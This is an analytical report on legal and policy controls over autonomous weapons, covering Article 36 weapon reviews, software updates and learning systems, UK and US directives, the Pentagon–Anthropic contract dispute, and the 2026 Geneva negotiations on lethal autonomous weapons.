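Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The protocol has more than 170 parties, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol but review weapons anyway.

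The reviewer may be a standing committee or a single official. The reviewer first checks whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon. If none does, the reviewer asks whether the weapon's normal use would break a general rule, such as the ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a military target. The reviewer doesn't count possible misuse. The reviewer can then approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions.

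Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can write those findings into instructions for commanders. For the launcher drone, the instructions might allow use only over open farmland, in daylight and for at most thirty minutes, which would restrict what the officer could order on any mission.

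Passing a review doesn't mean that a person will control each attack. American reviewers ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a banned category, and a weapon with nobody in the loop could pass all three tests. *Evaluating human control* (2017), a paper by the campaign group Article 36, proposed strengthening national reviews so that they could help enforce a future treaty rule on human control. Reviewers already have some power to insist on human control. Buchan says that if the technical experts can't show that a system is predictable enough, the reviewer may have to confine it to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout its use.

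Software that only recommends targets may escape legal review. Buchan thinks a system like Lavender needs review because it feeds directly into targeting, which makes it a "means of warfare" under Article 36. But he says the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

Reviewers also depend on the developer for most of the evidence they need. They have to foresee a weapon's effects in normal use, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* notes that AI performance can be unreliable and hard to evaluate. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, written by British barristers for the arms industry, advises developers that whoever organises the evidence well in effect sets the pace of the review. This is good advice for a seller, but it also means that the reviewer mostly sees what the seller chose to measure.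 A state that buys a weapon must still conduct its own review rather than rely on the opinion of the seller or another government.

### Software updates

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss a scenario in which enemy crews pile tyres on their tanks and a weapon's software stops recognising the tanks. Engineers may need to retrain the software within hours, but a central office handles the US Army's legal reviews. If soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the old legal opinion no longer applies and the office has to write a new one.

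It's unclear whether the retraining is a substantial change. The intended target is still a tank, but software that has learned to ignore tyres, or to expect them, may now react differently to a lorry carrying tyres to a garage. A lawyer can't tell whether it will from a description of the update, and often the engineer can't either. Somebody has to run new trials, because the 300 trials of the old version don't establish a bound for the new one. With an update every day, keeping the bound at 1% would take 300 new trials a day. Reusing stored pictures takes less work and shows whether old mistakes have come back, but if engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same pictures, it will do well on those pictures and not necessarily on others.

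McKee and Colclough suggest letting lawyers in the field make a first assessment, letting regional headquarters approve changes to a weapon that has already passed a full review, or setting up a faster central board. Any of these would speed up the legal opinion but not the trials. A unit's own lawyer may also find it hard to refuse a commander who wants the drones back that evening.

Governments and others disagree about how much a weapon must change before it needs a new review. Britain has said that it reviews any change in a system's use or capability, and Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. In the Geneva draft, the GGE on LAWS asks for a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how the weapon chooses and attacks targets or on its effects. Stop Killer Robots wants to delete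 "significant" because it allows lenient readings. That worry is reasonable, since the army that wants the update would also decide whether it is significant. But if lawyers had to review every corrected spelling mistake in a menu, they would have less time for updates that matter more. An army could instead retest every change to the targeting software automatically and send the lawyers any version whose results differ.

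Procurement rules make all this harder. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) points out that governments still buy in a single fixed delivery, although they expect software to change weekly and AI models daily. Even an unmodified model can get worse as the enemy and the surroundings change. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system can test well and then fail six months into operational use. In the United States, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the core rules on buying software explicitly covered testing for a targeting AI only when combined with supplementary guidance.

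### Weapons that keep learning

The software in the tyre example is fixed between updates, but a continually learning system would change itself as it operated. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, explains that this weakens certification because approval applies to a system at one point in time, under specified conditions, and a learning system keeps changing afterwards. She notes that the drones in the Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia reports were not learning from battlefield data.

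If an army launches 100 drones with fixed software, they all make the same kinds of mistake, so the army can learn about the other 99 by testing one. If each drone learns from what it sees, the army soon has 100 different weapons that no one has tested. An enemy could also influence what they learn. If a drone learned from apparent successes, for example, enemy crews could put decoys on milk tankers and let it attack a few, so that it learned to treat milk tankers as targets.

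Training a model on new examples can also make it lose what it learned before, a problem called "catastrophic forgetting". JSP 936 therefore requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. A drone that adapts to recognise tanks with tyres might within hours become worse at recognising ambulances.

JSP 936 doesn't ban learning in the field, but says planning should cover how to control and check it. The Geneva draft's safeguard against weapons changing their own mission parameters explicitly covers real-time learning. A drone could comply with this safeguard and still change what it recognises as a launcher, unless "mission parameters" includes the target profile.

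It is safer to let drones collect data but not learn from it themselves. Engineers retrain the software at a base, testers run their trials, and a named person releases the new version to every drone. The army adapts more slowly, perhaps by a day, and loses some drones and targets in the meantime, but it knows which software its drones are running. The problem extends beyond weapons. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists repeatable behaviour and evidence that stays current among the assumptions that AI undermines when it plans and carries out tasks in several steps.

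### Safeguards and their costs

Designers and commanders can also make it easier for reviewers to catch mistakes. (The figures below are illustrative.)

Capping the number of strikes each reviewer can approve protects the time for each check. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, a reviewer could complete 32 in an eight-hour shift without a break. If the army set the cap at 25 per shift and the software blocked further approvals, approving 1,000 targets in a day would take 40 shifts, and an army with fewer reviewers would have to strike fewer targets. A reviewer could still approve all 25 in ten minutes, so an hourly limit is also needed, though neither limit would suit a ship under missile attack.

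Requiring a second source for each target causes delay, since another drone may take 20 minutes to arrive and the launcher may have left by then. The second source helps only if it is independent of the first, so JSP 936 says that where AI advises an operator, the project should identify other sources of information and where they come from.

Displaying the age of the data takes almost no effort, but designers have to pick the right date. The American military reportedly kept revalidating the Minab school as a target, so a screen showing the last validation date would have made the data look recent. The operator needs the date of the newest picture that someone examined.

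With expiry times, that date determines whether a target can still be struck. Approval to strike a vehicle might lapse after ten minutes, and a building might drop off the target list unless an analyst has checked a new picture within 90 days. At the 30 minutes per site assumed earlier for Iran, checking 1,000 buildings every quarter would keep about one full-time analyst busy. That is a small workload for fixed sites. Keeping up is harder during a war, when targets expire while analysts are busy and analysts are tempted to renew them all at once without looking.

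The interface, as well as the regulations, must let an operator refuse a strike. If approving takes one click, refusing or asking for another look should too. Some launchers will escape during that second look. A commander could still overrule the operator, but the decision would be recorded under the commander's name. JSP 936 requires organisations to make people of any rank feel safe discussing problems with an AI system. That is useful during development, but it doesn't give an operator the right to refuse a particular strike.

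Logs let investigators see what the operator saw, how long the operator looked and which version of the software was running. The system can make tampering detectable by computing a short code from each record and including it in the next. If anyone later alters a record, the codes after it no longer match. Whoever controls the whole log could recompute every code, so somebody outside the unit has to hold a copy of the latest one. Logs take up storage and bandwidth, and an enemy who captures them learns how the army chooses targets. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its log, so it has to send the records back first, which it can't do when the link is jammed. In that case only the record made before launch survives.

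### How JSP 936 works in practice

JSP 936 applies to projects across the Ministry of Defence, from targeting software to personnel systems. It does not list acceptable and unacceptable weapons. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and that most concepts could probably be made acceptable. According to its cover note, policy is based on meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement.

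A team that wanted to buy the launcher drone would first assess the project's ethical risks and give it a rating, which determines who has to approve it. Individual commands can approve projects with minor or moderate risks. The most serious cases go to the second permanent secretary, who is one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. AI that helps to apply force merits "special attention" in addition to its rating.

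The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. If the team assumes that an operator will catch most of the drone's mistakes, the rating goes down, and the project may need approval only at a lower level. Yet the approver ought to question whether the operator can catch those mistakes. The directive would be stronger if it required teams to measure that ability before counting it as a safeguard.

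The team must then set performance targets and show that the weapon meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The directive gives no figures, so 300 trials without a failure may or may not be enough. Where AI replaces an existing method, the team may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. But that works only if someone has measured the old risk, such as how often the army's own observers mistake lorries for launchers.

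Once the drone is in service, its users must monitor its performance "at an appropriate rate" and withdraw it if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. According to CSIS, contracts do not yet include concrete terms for this monitoring. Each part of the ministry must also submit a yearly statement, with auditable evidence, on how it has applied the ethical principles.

So far, these requirements work less well in practice than on paper. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were unfinished, and teams that can't comply with a requirement may tailor it if they assess and manage the added risk. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes implementation as at a "formative stage" and identifies the shortage of qualified staff as the greatest difficulty. Every major part of the ministry now has a senior officer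 for responsible AI, but those officers oversee procedures and don't test or certify anything. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* reports limits on both the supply of outside services that check AI systems and the demand for them.

Guidance has since improved. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published a practitioner's handbook with templates for recording what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Whittaker notes in *AI and Defence* that the handbook's section on law and ethics was still in development when he wrote. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas where JSP 936 is difficult to apply, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

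Outsiders can't easily judge whether the procedure works. The ministry's toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of AI ethics cards. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing and more transparency. JSP 936 already formally requires testing, so the larger gap is in transparency.

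### Checking another country's weapons

Outsiders would find a rival's weapons much harder to check than the British procedure. Two drones can have identical hardware, yet one waits for approval and the other attacks on its own because a single software setting differs. An inspector could examine the setting, but the owner could change it the next day.

A drone's hardware can sometimes prove that nobody was in control. A drone with no antenna or cable can't send an operator a request for approval, which is partly why Ukrainian specialists concluded that the drone in Zaporizhzhia had no human pilot. An antenna shows only that an operator could have approved the strike, not that anyone did.

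Logs would be more direct evidence. A state accused of letting software attack a clinic could show a neutral body the operator's approval and the video. If the state had deposited the log's latest code with that body each day, the body could confirm that nobody had altered the record since. But the record could have been false from the start, because software can log an approval that no operator gave. The state would also have to reveal how it chooses targets, and many governments would rather remain under suspicion than disclose that.

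Confidence-building measures are less demanding. France has proposed that states exchange information on how they review weapons and agree on best practices, and Britain, the United States and four other countries have jointly published a list of good practices. Sharing a procedure takes little effort and may help the many states that have none. But it doesn't show how a state applied the procedure to a particular drone, and Buchan notes that states usually keep the reviews themselves secret. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Britain has joined the consensus in Geneva on preparing an instrument. However, the December 2025 draft only encourages a voluntary exchange of practices, subject to security and commercial secrecy, and doesn't provide for inspections.

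States could instead limit features that others can observe. They might require every armed drone above a certain range to carry a working link to an operator, restrict the size of the explosive charge, or keep autonomous weapons out of towns. Satellites, captured drones and witnesses could expose some violations. But operators could leave a required link unused, and a limit on explosives would also restrict piloted drones, which nobody in this debate wants to ban. The way a drone flies is also weak evidence of whether a person or software chose its target, as with the V2U.

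A rule can change what armies do even if no inspector enforces it. Armed forces train commanders to take precautions in attack, for example, and sometimes punish those who don't. But a state that suspects its rival of having a hidden setting has a reason to prepare one too. The Geneva draft would leave investigation to the state that used the weapon, through "effective internal mechanisms". The American inquiry into the Minab school strike, which is still unpublished, is one such mechanism.

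## National rules and the Geneva talks

States mostly check their own weapons, so the rules they use matter a great deal. The best-known national rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. It permits autonomous weapons and sets out how to get approval for them. It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does.

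### What the American directive requires

The central requirement is that weapons be designed to let the people who command and operate them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the mission. Nobody has to approve the strike itself. An officer who studies the farmland and decides that a drone can lawfully search it for missile launchers for thirty minutes may have exercised enough judgement before take-off.

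Most US autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before it enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place, and the three decide again. They consider whether the design leaves room for human judgement, how the weapon performed in realistic tests and whether lawyers have cleared it. They approve a type of weapon, so they would not review a particular drone search.

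This senior review doesn't apply to weapons that attack only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, such as a drone that finishes its approach to a tank its pilot picked. Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, such as the Phalanx gun, are also exempt if they select only objects as targets. The same goes for supervised weapons that protect deployed drones, and for autonomous systems that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons, but not the legal review.

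The launcher drone fits none of these exemptions and would need both approvals. This requirement is a real hurdle, but it is only department policy, which an administration can rewrite without asking Congress.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days to account for AI's growing capabilities, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, after the deadline had passed, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

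In April, the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how its forces choose targets. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It also describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, and that relying on AI alone raises moral and legal dilemmas that call for clear ethical guidelines, which it doesn't provide.

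A Pentagon official asked about the doctrine told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may accurately describe how American forces operate now, but the directive doesn't require it, so the practice could change without breaking any rule.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

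Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier could set stricter limits than the directive does. AP reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that even the most advanced AI is "simply not reliable enough" for weapons that work without human oversight, and that nobody has yet built the safeguards that civilians and soldiers would need. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) quotes him and reports that the administration then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

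The Pentagon has a reasonable point that a government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, while a company that can forbid lawful uses of its product has power over military decisions that nobody elected it to hold. But if Amodei is right about reliability, a weapon that used Claude to choose its targets should fail the directive's own tests, and the two sides would be arguing about something the Pentagon shouldn't be doing anyway. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can also buy elsewhere. Trump instead tried to stop every federal agency from using Claude, and Hegseth applied a label meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries.

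Anthropic sued over these measures, and AP's June report mentions no settlement.

OpenAI's reported contract wording bars the Pentagon from using the company's AI to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the directive requires appropriate human judgment, not human control, and it allows autonomous weapons after review. Unless some other rule requires human control, the clause forbids very little, and a new directive could make it forbid less. Varella cites five academics, among them Jessica Dorsey and Elke Schwarz, who argue that companies can't be the last check on unreasonable government demands. If they are right, the limits have to come from law, which the Geneva talks are supposed to produce.

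### What the December 2025 draft would have done

In 2023, states gave the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems three years to write "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised the draft text after each round of talks. The December 2025 version would have banned some of these weapons and regulated the others.

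The draft prohibited attacks on civilians and the use of weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise can't comply with IHL. All of that is already illegal with any weapon. A more specific ban covered using a weapon whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Suppose the officer whose drone searches for launchers doesn't know how its software reacts to traffic, and a busy road crosses the search area. Sending the drone there would break this rule even if it happened to hit a launcher.

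The draft would also have barred states from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully, except for small numbers kept for training and developing countermeasures. The chair borrowed this exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers called it a loophole, partly because the draft left out that convention's reporting requirements.

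Every other lethal autonomous weapon would have needed "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Besides the limits on area, duration and number of attacks described earlier, this meant a responsible chain of command in which a human gives due regard to ethics and assesses the legal obligations, paying particular attention to what happens when the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. States would also have been expected to confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, provide interfaces that people can understand, and take steps against automation bias.

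Most of these measures were only recommendations, because they used the word "should". The draft also did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed such a ban in August 2026, covering any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase taken from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. This rule would still allow the launcher drone, but it would ban a drone that searched a town for infantry, however accurate its software.

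### What states removed before September

The GGE adopted its final text by consensus in the early hours of Saturday 5 September 2026. The adoption is officially dated Friday 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening so that delegates could finish.

Much of the cutting happened on that last day. According to the Washington Post, as summarised by IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document. The cameras were off and civil society observers had been asked to leave. Both delegations had about ten legal experts each, nearly double the number many other countries had. 谭 adds that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

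The Post relied on three people who knew about the talks and on documents it had seen, and neither government answered its questions. But other evidence supports the outline of its account. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Austria complained a week later in open session that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

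| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | By the adoption in September 2026 | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" from it, with exceptions | Removed | The chair, after some states objected to treaty language |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed | Russia and the United States, among others |
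| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed | Russia and the United States |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent, then restored by July | Removed | Russia and the United States, among others |
| Governing law | International law, in particular IHL | Narrower | Israel wanted IHL alone; the United States proposed law applicable in armed conflict |
| Changes to existing weapons | A review if the impact is significant | No agreed rule | Unclear; the United States said the group needed more time |
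| Targets | Military objects only | Limit gone by July | Unclear |
| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | Britain and Israel, among others |

The December draft didn't contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". Observers asked in January for them to be restored, and a paragraph in the July draft required weapons to have all four qualities. Negotiators removed that requirement in September, and Human Rights Watch rightly lists it among that month's losses.

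The chair deleted the manufacturing clause a day before the late-night session. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations couldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He suggested that later negotiators might take it up again. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia also wanted wording on transfers and the risk of weapons ending up in the wrong hands.

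The Post also reported that the two powers deleted a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. That would be the most serious cut on the list, but it's hard to reconcile with the December draft, which called for a human assessment of legal obligations but not a review of each target. A weapon that needed human review of each target it found would hardly be autonomous under the group's own definition. The requirement may have entered the text later, or the Post may have paraphrased the legal assessment.

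It is similarly unclear whether the report includes the rule against weapons changing their own mission parameters. In the week after the adoption, France listed it among the subjects missing from the report. Yet a United Nations transcript shows that on the last evening Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters. Either the paragraph was removed overnight or France meant that it lacked detail.

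The adopted text still includes a definition, the prohibitions on weapons that can't comply with IHL, a requirement for control and human judgment, and provisions on accountability, but it creates no legal obligations. Türkiye stated for the record that it accepted the word "must" only as a description of duties each state already has, and that it isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, the source of the rule on weapons reviews.

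### Why the word order mattered

The change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" mattered because states had different weapons in mind. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, Israel said the older phrase could suggest that a person controls the weapon throughout its operation. It wanted to include judgement exercised through design, mission planning and activation. Britain supported the change because it regards human action as only one of the controls that keep an attack lawful. Another example of a control is a software boundary that stops a launcher drone from leaving an area of farmland.

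Pakistan replied that such boundaries are also human control because people set them. Norway also disliked the change. It wanted people to be able to make judgements and also apply them to the weapon, but it would accept the new order if the surrounding paragraphs made that clear.

Delegations found the surrounding paragraphs harder to agree on. One of the chair's proposals said that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the use would be lawful. Pakistan pointed out that an officer who concluded in good faith before launch that the attack was lawful would satisfy this wording, no matter what the drone could do afterwards. Norway added that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians sometimes requires a fresh judgement when circumstances change. Israel had the opposite objection, that the wording might require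 a human determination for each use.

Ireland suggested requiring that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout an operation. Singapore answered that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that Ireland's wording did not require constant control, only that someone be able to act on a judgement whenever the law calls for one.

Norway seems right about ship defence, since the crew can switch the gun off between attacks. But Norway's reading would rule out more than the country acknowledges. If a jammer has cut the link to the drone hunting a launcher and a school bus then drives up to the launcher, the officer can't act on any new judgement. That reading might still allow a short search of empty land, where nothing relevant is likely to change, but a four-hour search near a village would be very hard to justify.

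The ICRC took a middle position, saying that existing law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon but does require people to control its effects in each attack. It regarded the draft's list of measures as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, with details that vary, while Canada and Israel saw the list as a set of options. The adopted text is closer to Israel's reading than to Norway's, because it says that people exercise control directly or indirectly and leaves out some of the guidance on how to do so in practice, an omission that Panama regretted.

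### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, considered whether to turn these elements into a treaty. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, but the proposal failed. Early on Saturday morning, the conference agreed that states would "elaborate" an instrument by consensus by 2028. AP's report, carried by WFTV as *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, notes that states did not commit to binding rules.

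The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be a new protocol to the CCW, binding on the states that join it, or a non-binding political declaration. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) cites a press release from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calling the mandate a significant step forward because drafting can now begin. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, called it "pushing the can down the road". Both descriptions are fair. The previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, so drafting one is an advance, but two more years of talks could end with a restatement of existing law.

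**Russia** led the opposition. In September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, it said that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. In November, Russia used delaying tactics from the first day and diplomats accused it of acting in bad faith, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting.

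**The United States** also opposed a commitment to a treaty, but the same diplomats said its delegates tried to find an outcome everyone could accept. In September it asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings and expert subgroups to work out how existing law applies. During the November conference it said Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that week. This may be a change of tone, since its delegation had refused to accept the term "human control" in March. However, discussing control with China does not commit the United States to anything in Geneva.

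China reportedly expressed support for, or at least openness to, a new protocol. Its September statement was vaguer and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate. Because Russia was blocking a treaty, China could appear open without having to accept a particular text, so its position remains largely untested.

**Britain** welcomed the September text and wanted a new mandate that could "command broad support", but did not say whether the result should be binding. Antena 3 lists Britain with France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. That list is hard to reconcile with Antena 3's report, in the same article, that European and NATO states backed a protocol or were open to one, and with France's statement in September that it could accept a negotiating mandate. Britain's inclusion is at least consistent with what its diplomats said, and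 avoided saying, in public.

A clear majority of countries supports a treaty, but the published totals count different things. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that favour binding rules in principle. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 100 supported them at the conference. In September 2025, 42 countries were willing to negotiate from the GGE's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later the number had grown to 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

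### How consensus works, and the ways around it

Under the CCW's consensus rule, any single party can block a proposal, so Russia can stop a treaty even if the other 127 parties support it. The rule also affects drafting. Because one objection can block the whole report, the chair has to remove whatever the most reluctant state won't accept. The deleted paragraph on manufacturing is an example.

The consensus rule has defenders, including South Korea, India and Japan, which all argued in September for keeping the major powers in the talks. A treaty signed only by countries without autonomous weapons wouldn't restrain the armies that use them. But the major powers stay partly because the rule lets them block anything they dislike.

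Article 8 of the CCW offers another route to negotiations. Stop Killer Robots explains that any party can propose negotiating a protocol, and the UN secretary-general then asks the others for their views. If a majority (at least 65 parties) agrees, the UN convenes a conference open to all states. The 70 parties ready to negotiate would be enough if they all supported this procedure, but many have said only that they want negotiations within the CCW. Convening a conference also doesn't settle how it would adopt a text. In September, Panama suggested exploring this option.

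States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks elsewhere because rival processes could deepen divisions.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no country can block a resolution there. Its disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In December 2024 the full Assembly adopted another by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). That resolution led to a meeting in New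 York in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended.

These majorities are weak evidence of support for limits on weapons. The resolutions are recommendations, and they asked only for reports and discussions, so a government could vote for them and still oppose what the talks are meant to produce.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records two related votes from December 2025. The Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 to 5, with the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. It adopted another, demanding human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 to 9, with Britain, France, Russia and the United States among those opposed. All four have nuclear weapons, and the resolution also envisaged eliminating them, so their votes are poor evidence of what they think about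 human control.

### Whether existing law is enough

bdnews24 (2026) reports that Russia and the United States argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The law of war applies to every weapon, and an indiscriminate attack is illegal whether a gunner or a computer aims it. Israel agrees, and regards human control as a way to comply with the law rather than a separate legal requirement. If a weapon complies reliably without much human control, a treaty requiring that control would ban it needlessly, even though it might kill fewer civilians than the alternatives. India argues more cautiously that the technology is changing too quickly for fixed rules and that states shouldn't stigmatise it.

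Supporters of a treaty mostly accept that the law applies. In den Bosch summarised their concern as a possible gap in accountability, because the law's duties fall on states and people while a machine selects the target. Austria makes the more practical argument that without common rules, each country will interpret the law differently.

The September debate is good evidence for Austria's view. The negotiators all accepted the duty to take precautions, but disagreed about whether an officer can finish fulfilling it before launch. Under Israel's reading, a drone without a radio link could search for hours after one careful decision, while under Norway's, somebody might have to be able to intervene. The states that wrote the existing law disagree on this point, so it makes little sense to say that the law settles it.

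That doesn't show that a treaty is necessary. States could agree on an interpretation in a non-binding document, and armies could put it into their manuals. The American proposal to work through how each rule applies and to exchange national practices would be useful if governments did it honestly. But states that are not parties to Additional Protocol I, such as Türkiye and the United States, don't have the same treaty duties as the others. A manual wouldn't change that, but a new protocol could for the states that joined it.

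The case for a binding treaty is stronger for rules that existing law doesn't already contain. Existing law allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers, so no interpretation of it will produce a general ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC is concerned about the risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons. The moral arguments for human control also support this ban. States that want the ban will have to write it into a treaty, but it wasn't in the text the GGE adopted, and under the new mandate any one of 128 countries can keep it out.

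## The House of Lords inquiry of 2023 and the government's reply

While the Geneva talks continue, Britain's own policy largely determines how much control its forces keep over their weapons. A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 examining that policy. Part of its work continued a dispute that had begun five years earlier, when other peers objected to the government's definition of an autonomous weapon.

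### The definition dispute of 2018

In 2018 the government called a system autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon could do that. A drone that searches farmland and dives at whatever matches a stored picture of a missile launcher doesn't understand why an officer wants the launcher destroyed, so it was not autonomous under this definition, even if nobody could intervene after launch.

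The Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called this definition "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world and gave the government eight months to change it, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. The peers feared that Britain could drift into using more and more autonomous weapons without thinking about it. Airforce Technology quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey as saying that most states at the UN used the simpler test of whether a weapon operates without further human intervention after launch, or selects and engages targets by itself. PoliticsHome's *Government risks ‘stumbling into dangerous territory’ over the use of ‘killer robots’* reports that the peers also found Britain at odds with most of its NATO allies, including the United States.

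Noam Lubell, a law professor at Essex, later described the confusion this caused. In the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), the transcripts of the second inquiry, he recalls that one ally would say it used autonomous weapons under human supervision, while the other, talking about the same systems, said it had none and never would. The British government's definition excluded every weapon it had, so it could promise never to use autonomous weapons without giving up any of its weapons.

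### The policy of 2022

In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published the policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* alongside its strategy for military AI. Under the policy, weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". The statement also set out five ethical principles for all military AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. It gave no working definition of an autonomous weapon.

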